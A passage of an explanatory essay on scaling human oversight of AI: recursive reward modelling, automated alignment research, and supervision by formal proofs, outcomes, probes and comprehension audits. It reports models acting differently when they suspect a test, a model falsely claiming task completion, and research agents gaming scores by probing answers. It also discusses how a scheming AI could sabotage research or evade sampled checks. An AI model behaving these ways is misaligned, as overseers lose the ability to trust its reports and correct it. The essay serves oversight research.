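The easiest way to measure how often people catch flaws is to plant some, as Leike suggested. A user who secretly removed trials from 100 good reviews would soon learn that people catch the flaw in only about one in ten. But the assistants may recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An assistant that tries harder when it suspects a test would make the user's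 catch rate look better than it usually is.

Experts can also audit a random sample of approved work, taking far more time than the original judge had. If 5% of the approved reviews had a serious hidden flaw, an audit of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The warning sign is approval that rises during training while audited quality stays flat, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers have to keep the audit results out of the training. If the AI also trains on the experts' verdicts, the remaining errors will be the ones experts miss. On tasks beyond every expert, an audit may find nothing wrong because the auditors miss the same flaws as the original judge.

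Outcomes may eventually show whether a judgement was right, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge stands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding the wait by using research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended. The researchers know how things turned out, but the AI and the non-experts it is helping do not. The researchers can then measure how well assisted judgement works on problems that people have managed to solve, though this may overstate how well it works on unsolved ones.

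Detectors that read a model's internal activity are less promising so far. An earlier version of the one Wen and colleagues tried had almost perfectly identified the bad code of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code on a secret cue. But the detector did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models, which had picked up misleading habits from ordinary training.

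### All at once, or task by task?

Most of the evidence suggests that assisted judgement will fail at different times on different tasks. Which flaws a user can catch depends on what the assistants can check, and that varies by type of flaw, even within a single medical review. In debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, help clearly benefited judges who lacked information but made very little difference to those who lacked ability. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion four times as often as the previous generation on the impossible programming task, but its rate stayed at zero on Apollo's other tests of covert action. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured were also smooth, with no sudden drop where extra optimisation started to do harm.

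Many tasks could fail together in two ways. If one model assists with all of them, a blind spot in that model affects them all. An AI that gets better at recognising when anyone can check its work can also use that ability on every task. Leike raised this possibility, and the change between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is a small sign that such an ability can appear within a single release.

A gradual failure may also look sudden to the people who discover it. In the invented example, the share of reviews with a missing trial grew by about three percentage points a round. A hospital that first audited the reviews properly after twenty rounds would find that 78% of them were misleading, although approval had never been higher.

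## Does the method need to work indefinitely?

In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that a method that stopped scaling could only be a stopgap. By 2022, Leike thought a stopgap might be enough. He wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that RRM "won't scale indefinitely", but that it only has to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems would then help find the next method.

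Suppose RRM can produce an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, but RRM breaks down for more capable AIs. Developers could run thousands of copies of that AI and have them work out how to supervise its successor. If the copies find a method that works, developers won't need RRM for more capable AIs. Leike, then at OpenAI, described this as his team's overall plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

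Carlsmith argues that building such an AI researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the researcher. The plan might still work if they could build only the researcher.

The plan depends on three premises:

- People with AI help can judge alignment research well enough to train an AI to do it and to act on the results.
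- An AI that is good enough to do the research is not yet too dangerous to use.
- The research keeps pace with AI's growing capabilities.

### Is the AI researcher safe enough to use?

Leike expected an AI that does alignment research to need less alignment than one that runs a company. The research AI could know little about biology or human society, and it wouldn't need an internet connection, a lasting memory, long-term goals or the ability to run arbitrary code. Some critics replied that good alignment research takes the kind of flexible planning that makes an AI dangerous. Leike's counterexample was a program that proves mathematical theorems. It would speed up some of the research, and a simple proof checker could confirm its results.

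The research agents of 2026 don't fit Leike's description well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that worked for up to 48 hours, searched the web, wrote programs to train other models, and kept a memory file between sessions. Developers might be able to restore at least one of his safeguards without losing much. When the researchers cut off the agents' internet access, they detected no difference, although they tried this only once.

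Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, considers most current models fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he worries more about training that companies have barely begun. An AI that learns to run a business over a long period earns more reward if it gathers money and influence. It may develop goals of its own and then behave well in training so that nobody changes them. In 2023, he put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, and it was still his greatest concern in 2025.

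Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan". But the AI doing the research has to be aligned, and aligning it might require solving some of the problems people wanted to leave to it.

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert-level alignment research. So there should be a period when AI can do useful alignment research and disaster has not yet happened. But an AI that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own, might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Developers could try to prevent scheming, detect it, or get good research out of a scheming AI anyway. Carlsmith finds the last option frightening, and thinks it would probably require people to be very good at judging the research itself.

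### Which research can people judge?

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number improved, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tests. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These judgments are less clear-cut, but people have made them fairly well in physics and biology because new experiments and mathematical checks expose mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, experiments and mathematics don't help much. People mostly have to think about the claims, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

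Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith would use the experimental work to test and improve the methods for judging the conceptual work.

He also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because Bob probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove very little. Similarly, a reviewer can usually assume that a human colleague was trying to do good research. With an AI, the reviewer may have to rely entirely on what is in the paper, even if the AI is no better at research than the colleague.

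In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks. Even so, he thinks a human-level AI researcher is in sight and that developers may not have to solve the whole problem first.

One reason is that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas. AI could also make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, keeping the promising ones and repeating the most interesting experiments. Leike adds that people will be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher does, because it will be working in their own field.

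In a post on X that April, Leike (2026) said that most alignment research isn't "very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His plan therefore depends on starting with the measurable part and using it to make the rest easier to judge.

### Convincing research from an AI with no hidden aims

Before releasing each new AI, developers must decide whether the research as a whole shows that it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider this difficult. They call the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI is not scheming. If developers find the estimate good enough, they release the AI, and it helps assess its successor.

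Leike's plan was supposed to make it unnecessary for RRM to work at every step, but it creates another series of steps, in which an error at any one can undermine those that follow. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the new AI is going to do alignment research, whoever assesses it also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next AI.

They assume that none of the AI researchers is scheming, and that the researchers don't simply fail to find a solution. Even then, developers could end up confident in an unsafe AI. They can't release it somewhere it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the new AI from that evidence, which is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

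Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a mistaken assessment in alignment research could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the error.

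Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", so the model taking the test can see what it is for. When AI starts designing its own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it. AI can also produce far more research than people have time to read.

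### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned that a set of sound papers could lead to a wrong conclusion. They imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but all ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, the papers may all be misleading in the same way.

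A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the new AI is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a safe AI always passes and a scheming AI passes half the time. The new AI passes all ten tests. A scheming AI would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that (0.5^10), so the reviewer lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

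Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming AI would pass every test. The chance that a scheming AI passes all ten is then 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10%. The chance that the new AI is scheming is 9.2%, more than ninety times the first estimate.

| Evidence and how the reviewer treats it | Chance that the AI is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten papers, no doubt about the theory | 0.1% |
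| Ten papers, 10% doubt about each, treated as separate doubts | 0.25% |
| Ten papers, 10% doubt shared by all of them | 9.2% |
| Twenty papers, 10% doubt shared by all of them | 9.1% |
| The original ten papers, plus one that doesn't depend on the theory | 4.8% |

A careful reviewer might correctly give each paper a 10% chance of depending on a false theory, but still get the result in the second row by mistakenly treating the ten doubts as independent. It would then look almost impossible that all ten papers are misleading.

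More research of the same kind makes the mistake worse. Ten more papers that use the theory would hardly change the real risk, but the careful reviewer would then put it at about 1 in 156,000. A single paper that doesn't depend on the theory would roughly halve the risk.

In this example, the reviewer only has to notice one shared theory, but real connections can be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear connected. If you toss two fair coins and record how each one landed and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third.

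The connections can also change. Many papers might assume that an AI can't influence its own training. If a new AI learns to do that, those papers all stop being reliable at once.

### Why RRM and debate can't yet combine the papers

A debate judge usually needs to examine only the disputed part of an argument, because the parts together prove the claim. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on how their errors are connected, which the judge can't learn by examining any one part.

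RRM has the same difficulty. The user could give each of the ten papers to a different assistant, and every assistant could correctly report that the experiment was sound and the conclusion followed from the theory, without the user learning what assumptions the papers share. Another assistant could look for shared assumptions, but if it found none, the user couldn't be sure there were none. An assistant trained on the same data as the papers' author might take the same theory for granted.

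This also makes it harder to use the stable arguments from the debate research, which still hold if they contain a few mistakes. Here, a single mistake undermines all ten papers, even though they look like a stable argument because they are separate.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make progress:

- Test whether AI can make good predictions about sets of events that are connected with one another.
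- Develop new oversight methods for connected evidence, and see whether they help non-experts reach the conclusions that experts reach.
- Have one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team use AI to look for them.
- Have an AI condense a large collection of research into a few new studies, and score them by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them.

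The condensed studies would give people much less to read, but this score wouldn't reward an AI for exposing a false assumption. If all the original conclusions depend on the persona theory, a good condensed version will depend on it too. People might still be more likely to notice the assumption in three papers than in three hundred.

Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams can keep a reviewer from counting one doubt shared by ten papers as ten separate doubts, but only if someone knows that the papers share it.

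Bowkis and colleagues argue from theory and haven't measured how often such assumptions go unnoticed. Some researchers also think developers will be able to recover from their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently left AI safety research because he thinks current methods will be enough, says people can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures. He expects progress to stay smooth and no single new model to gain a decisive advantage. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes him alongside several researchers who are less confident.

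If he is right, a bad assessment would usually lead to a failure that developers could see and fix. That is plausible for an AI that is careless or cheats openly, but much less likely for a scheming AI, which has a reason to avoid small failures that would give it away.

### How much alignment research does AI do?

*Alignment is not solved* reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of Anthropic's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. Claude could run standard experiments with little help and did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models say and do in tests. It also carried out audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

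In an informal poll, Anthropic's managers in this area said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep the help.

Later in 2026, AI agents also began to choose what to try. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem like the one RRM is meant to solve. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

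Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' best ideas also worked well on maths and programming problems, while another worked on maths but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

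The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were right. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data. They say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, which supports Leike's view. They also conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing good tests, which is still a job for people.

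Chen and colleagues gave agents a task closer to everyday alignment work. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten known problems in small models, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and they reduced all ten. The best methods also improved results on tests that the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could keep improving their methods. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

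In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This experiment is the closest to Leike's plan because a weaker AI helped align a stronger one. But the audit tested for the same ten known problems, so it provided little evidence about problems nobody had thought to include.

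Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes between counting common failures, which benchmarks can do, and measuring whether alignment research has succeeded, which is extremely hard.

Claude also did much of the checking, which makes shared errors more likely. In the main experiments, the same version of Claude wrote the methods, approved the code and investigated suspected cheating. Another version did the audits and judged the results. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts produced the best method for any problem. But that figure includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in its own work. The benchmarks came from many research groups, so the results don't depend on Claude's judgement alone.

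### Can the research keep up?

In a comment on Leike's 2022 essay, a reader objected that alignment work would always lag behind AI capabilities, so people would eventually lose control. Leike had answered a similar concern in the essay, arguing that once AI does most of the work, a company whose alignment methods are falling behind can move computing power from capabilities research to alignment.

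Extra computing doesn't speed up human judgement, though. Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days, of which 20 are spent on judgements that only people can make. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. A 100-day capabilities project with five days of such judgements would take 14.5 days. Capabilities research would move almost twice as fast, even though AI sped up the rest of both projects equally.

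Leike says decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time. But their share grows as everything else gets faster. In the example, it rises from 20% of the alignment project to 71%.

Chen and colleagues are also concerned that experiments could become much slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

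The evidence so far suggests that models are becoming better aligned, but developers may still fall behind. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to make up for the greater harm they could do. Hubinger warns that an AI system doing research might take a long time to solve the hardest problems, and competing companies may not wait. He therefore wants people to keep working on those problems, partly so that they know what to ask the AI and can judge its answers.

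### Which premise carries the most weight?

The plan depends most on people being able to judge alignment research. To know whether an AI researcher is safe to use, developers have to judge the evidence about it. If they can't judge it faster, giving the AI more computing power won't be enough to keep pace.

Judging individual experiments looks manageable, since the 2026 studies show that people can check measurable work and catch at least some of the cheating. Judging a large body of evidence is much harder, and neither study tested it. Leike is probably right that RRM doesn't have to work forever, but his plan needs it to work on one of the tasks where its ceiling may be lowest. Adding a few more levels of assistants wouldn't necessarily help, since the assistants could all share the same false assumption.

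Developers could make the plan safer by applying Leike's rule about unsupported work to the whole assessment. They would have to list the assumptions behind the assessment, estimate how likely each one is to be wrong, and refuse to release the AI if a single wrong assumption could overturn the conclusion. In the example with ten papers, they would report a 9% risk instead of 0.1%, and probably wouldn't release the AI. But the rule works only if someone notices that all ten papers depend on the same theory.

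## What could supervise AI beyond the reach of assisted judgement?

If nobody can judge an AI's work even with help, adding another layer of assistants won't change that. Supervision then has to rely on something other than a person's opinion of the work. Computers can check some proofs, and people can sometimes tell from the results whether a plan worked. Developers might also train an AI on work people can judge and then trust it with harder work, or try to read what it knows from its internal activity. They can refuse any work they can't follow. All of these methods still need some human judgement, though often of something simpler than the work.

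### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument so that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check it against the basic rules of logic. The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026).

A computer can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it. It checks every step, so a dishonest AI can't hide one false step among 10,000 true ones. This would solve the problem of long, fragile arguments, which the debate protocols had to reject, wherever someone can write those arguments formally.

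Until recently, writing a formal proof took too much work to be practical. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, took people about 20 years of labour and ran to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the main one. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean* (2026) that people have to trust only a small core program, the kernel, and that they can export a proof and check it with other software. Checking with other software is useful because Lean has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through.

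In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did, according to the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

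However, Lean code doesn't always prove what the paper claims. Xena counted 290 theorems with code in the release, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said it did. One paper offers a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the computer hasn't confirmed the main result.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with what the author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the computer will accept the proof.

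A Lean expert can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made the formal statement false. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a new claim, such as that a program is safe, had been stated correctly, because nobody would know in advance whether the claim should be provable.

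A formal statement about software can leave out a great deal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

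EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, on any input under 64 MB in a modelled version of the computer. No amount of testing could establish this. But a program that ignored its input and did nothing would also exit normally. To rule that out, someone has to write down what the program should do, which is easiest when people have already agreed on a precise description. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

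A person using formal proofs therefore has to judge the statement being proved, and whether the modelled computer behaves like the real one. Nobody knows how to write "this AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals" as a formal statement, so for now formal proofs can't settle that question, however good AI becomes at proving things.

### Waiting to see what happens

Nineteenth-century astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet. Few people could have checked their calculations. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope, about one degree from its predicted position. Friedl and colleagues use this case to show how something people can only infer may become something they can observe. People can then judge a prediction without following the reasoning behind it.

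Developers can reward an AI for outcomes in the same way. In the drug example, they would reward the model when patients recovered, even if neither the model nor its assistants could explain why the drug worked.

Outcomes arrive slowly, though, and training needs a lot of them. If each of InstructGPT's 50,000 comparisons had been between two new drugs, each needing its own trial, the feedback would have required 100,000 trials. Trials can also miss rare harms. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of never appearing among 3,000 patients (0.999^3000). If a harm takes 20 years to develop, the model will have been designing drugs for 20 years before training can correct for it.

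Outcomes that can't be undone matter most for alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists have mostly made progress by correcting mistakes, and that this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes after release, because the first bad result might be a catastrophe.

Rewarding outcomes can also give an AI a reason to do what supervision is supposed to prevent. It might seek money and influence, as Hubinger fears, or interfere with the measurement, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues' research agents did with their scores.

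Supervising AI by outcomes works best when the outcomes come quickly, are hard to fake and do little damage when they are bad. People still have to decide which outcomes count, how long to wait for them and whether the AI's plan is safe to try. Deciding whether it is safe requires them to judge work they may not understand.

### Training on easier work

Developers could avoid judging the hardest tasks by training an AI on similar tasks that they can judge, then relying on what it learned to carry over. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research, where developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train the AI to predict the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run, and check its predictions against the known results. An AI that predicted these well might have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, and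 might then design better tests.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Leike described in his talk. They trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the performance gap between the two it closed. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 84% after training on the weak model's labels, it has closed 80% of the gap.

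GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, but the gains hardly extended to reward modelling.

Later results are better. In 2025, Goel and colleagues found that stronger models surpassed their weaker teachers on a range of language tasks. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses the weak model's internal activity to predict whether each of its labels is right, and the strong model trains only on the labels predicted to be right. On factual questions, maths problems and chess puzzles, the strong model did about as well as one trained on correct answers, and sometimes better. The trained model could then teach the next, and performance kept improving over several rounds.

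This is encouraging for RRM, which also needs each generation not to pass on its mistakes. But a network that predicts whether labels are right presumably has to learn from some cases with known answers. The filter also removes the questions the teacher answers unreliably, so the student must learn to answer those by training on easier ones. With chess puzzles, researchers can check whether it has learned to do this, because they know the solutions.

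The weaker supervisor may not have to give a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model wrote comments on a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revised them. The revisions improved the stronger model's results on tests of reasoning and alignment. Training it on the best comments also improved its scores on following instructions and on difficult science questions. A comment only has to point in a useful direction, which is less demanding than deciding which of two answers is right. But the quality of the comments mattered a great deal, so someone or something still has to tell good comments from bad ones.

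Such gains may not carry over to the largest models, since one of the best ideas from Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody can measure generalisation to a task without judging the results on that task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could get around this by either developing a theory good enough to predict when generalisation will work or getting better at judging the hard task, perhaps with a method like RRM. They doubt that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing is strong evidence of generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers have trained models on those judgements.

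In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike warns that developers who mainly rely on generalisation are "flying blind", because if it stops working, they may not find out until it is too late. He accepts some generalisation, since an ordinary reward model already depends on it. But the outputs people rate for an ordinary reward model are a random sample from the tasks it is used on. If it gets 5% of a large sample wrong, it probably gets about 5% of the rest wrong too. The error rate on a sample of easy tasks doesn't provide a similar estimate for hard ones.

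Leike would therefore use generalisation to reduce the effort of judging, while keeping the ability to check any piece of work in full. He would also keep checking after release, so that a capable AI always has some chance of being checked. This saves a great deal of human time, but it only works for tasks that RRM can evaluate. For harder tasks, people have to decide, without being able to test their decision, whether the easy tasks are similar enough to the hard ones for generalisation to work.

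### Reading what the model knows

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on an AI's answers can't guarantee honesty, but their theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI. An honest AI and a dishonest one might differ internally in a way that people can see, even if they answer every checkable question identically.

The simplest such method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. Researchers show the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activity, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They then apply the probe to statements they can't check. Leike argues that this kind of training should find any simple pattern in the activity that helps distinguish true statements from false ones, which would make it very difficult for a model to hide relevant knowledge.

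Probes have had some success on questions whose answers researchers know, as in Gekhman and colleagues' tests of hidden knowledge and the filter in *Trust Functions*. They have been unreliable on harder tests. The methods Canavan and colleagues tested easily picked up on features other than whether a statement was true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a detector of bad code was near-perfect on a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on their own models.

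An imperfect probe might still be useful to someone willing to reject some of an AI's work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, ten of which hide a serious flaw. A probe flags nine of those ten, along with about 50 (5%) of the sound reports. Experts who can judge the reports need to read only the 59 flagged ones. If nobody can judge them, the user can throw out all 59, which loses about 5% of the sound reports and leaves one flawed report among the remaining 941.

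The calculation depends on knowing how often the probe is right, and researchers can measure that only on cases they understand. The results on detecting bad code show how misleading this measurement can be. Developers would also have to avoid training the AI to score well on the probe, since it might learn to change the activity the probe measures without fixing the flaw. And if the model's concepts don't match human ones, people may not know what the probe should detect.

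At present, reading a model's internals is better for flagging suspicious work than for confirming that work is safe. A person still has to choose the examples used to train a probe, and decide whether the probe detects what the model represents as true or only something that usually matches it, such as what a person would believe.

### Accepting only what people can follow

The remaining option is to keep AI's work within human understanding, by rejecting what people can't follow or by slowing down until they can. More time does help in some cases, as when people took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

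But companies have little reason to wait, and outsiders can't easily tell whether company staff still understand what they approve. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to check this. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. At short notice, the people responsible for it attend a meeting like a doctoral oral exam, where they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer the questions.

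If nobody on the team understands an important part of the work, the team fails. It then has to stop developing that work, and the company has to pause any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything. Individuals wouldn't be punished, since that would encourage them to cram or cheat.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a team would fail on 25% of its work, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random auditing is a good way to notice that a whole company is becoming unreliable, but not to find one dangerous mistake. If one piece of work out of 400 contains the mistake, 17 random audits have only about a 4% chance of including it. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose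 some cases by risk.

Their study of open-source AI projects suggests why companies might fail. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but wrote fewer than half as many comments per line. For changes made with AI, comments per line fell to 36% of the 2024 level.

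Relying on AI may also make people worse at judging. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new set of tools understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same happens to the people at the top of an RRM chain, assistants meant to extend what those people can judge could instead reduce it.

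Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. RRM needs help with explaining why a trained model behaves as it does, but the proposal doesn't require people to do this, since nobody in the industry fully can. A team could explain its code and experiments perfectly, pass the audit, and still not know whether its model was hiding something.

The main drawback of staying within human understanding is that companies give up work. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) describes this with a simple model in which people can read only a fixed number of changes to a program. Suppose a team can read 100 changes a day, 10% of all changes contain a fault, and readers catch 80% of the faults in what they read.

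| Changes per day | Faults | Faults caught | Faults that escape | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 200 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8% |

A team that limits its AI to 100 changes a day keeps escaping faults down to two, but gives up 90% of what the AI could have produced. This loss is an alignment tax, and it grows as AI gets faster. Gholinejad proposes that people instead review the decisions and requirements that the changes must follow, which are far fewer, and that software check each change against them. His paper promotes his own tool for doing this and reports no measured benefit. As with formal proof, people get something short to judge, but whatever they leave out of it goes unchecked.

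A company loses less by slowing down if its competitors slow down too. Bodkin and colleagues mention proposals to limit the computing power used to make AI more capable, and to require a delay before a new model may help with AI research. Such rules would give people more time for each judgement, but that helps only if they could eventually understand the work.

### Which ceiling does each method address?

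RRM might stop scaling because people can't judge some tasks, because AI becomes too capable to judge, or because judgements cost too much. None of these methods solves all three problems in a way that people could confirm, but each could work alongside RRM.

| Method | Which ceiling it could raise | How it could work with RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Capability and cost, for claims people can state formally | Assistants help the user check the statement, and a computer checks the proof |
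| Real-world outcomes | Task, where events eventually settle the question | Results reveal which assisted judgements were wrong |
| Training on easier work | Cost, and perhaps the others, though nobody could confirm it | People use RRM to check a random sample of the harder work |
| Reading internals | Capability, where the AI knows more than it explains | Probes warn the user which reports to distrust |
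| Accepting only what people can follow | Cost, if companies have to spend the time; otherwise none | Audits test whether assisted people understand what they approve |

Several of these methods could work together fairly well for software. An AI could write a program and a formal proof that it meets a list of requirements. Assistants could help the user look for missing requirements, which would be a much smaller job than reading the program. An auditor could then ask the user to explain the requirements without the assistants' help, and the company could release the program to a few customers first. A requirement that everyone missed would probably cause a failure that someone could see and fix.

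Deciding whether a new AI is scheming is much harder, because most of these protections are missing. There is no formal statement to prove, and a trial release could itself cause a disaster. Researchers can't check whether training on easier cases carries over to the hard one, and a scheming AI has a reason to behave well in any sample that people examine. The remaining options are probes and waiting. Probes aren't yet reliable enough to clear an AI as safe, and waiting helps only if researchers use the time to improve the probes or some other test.
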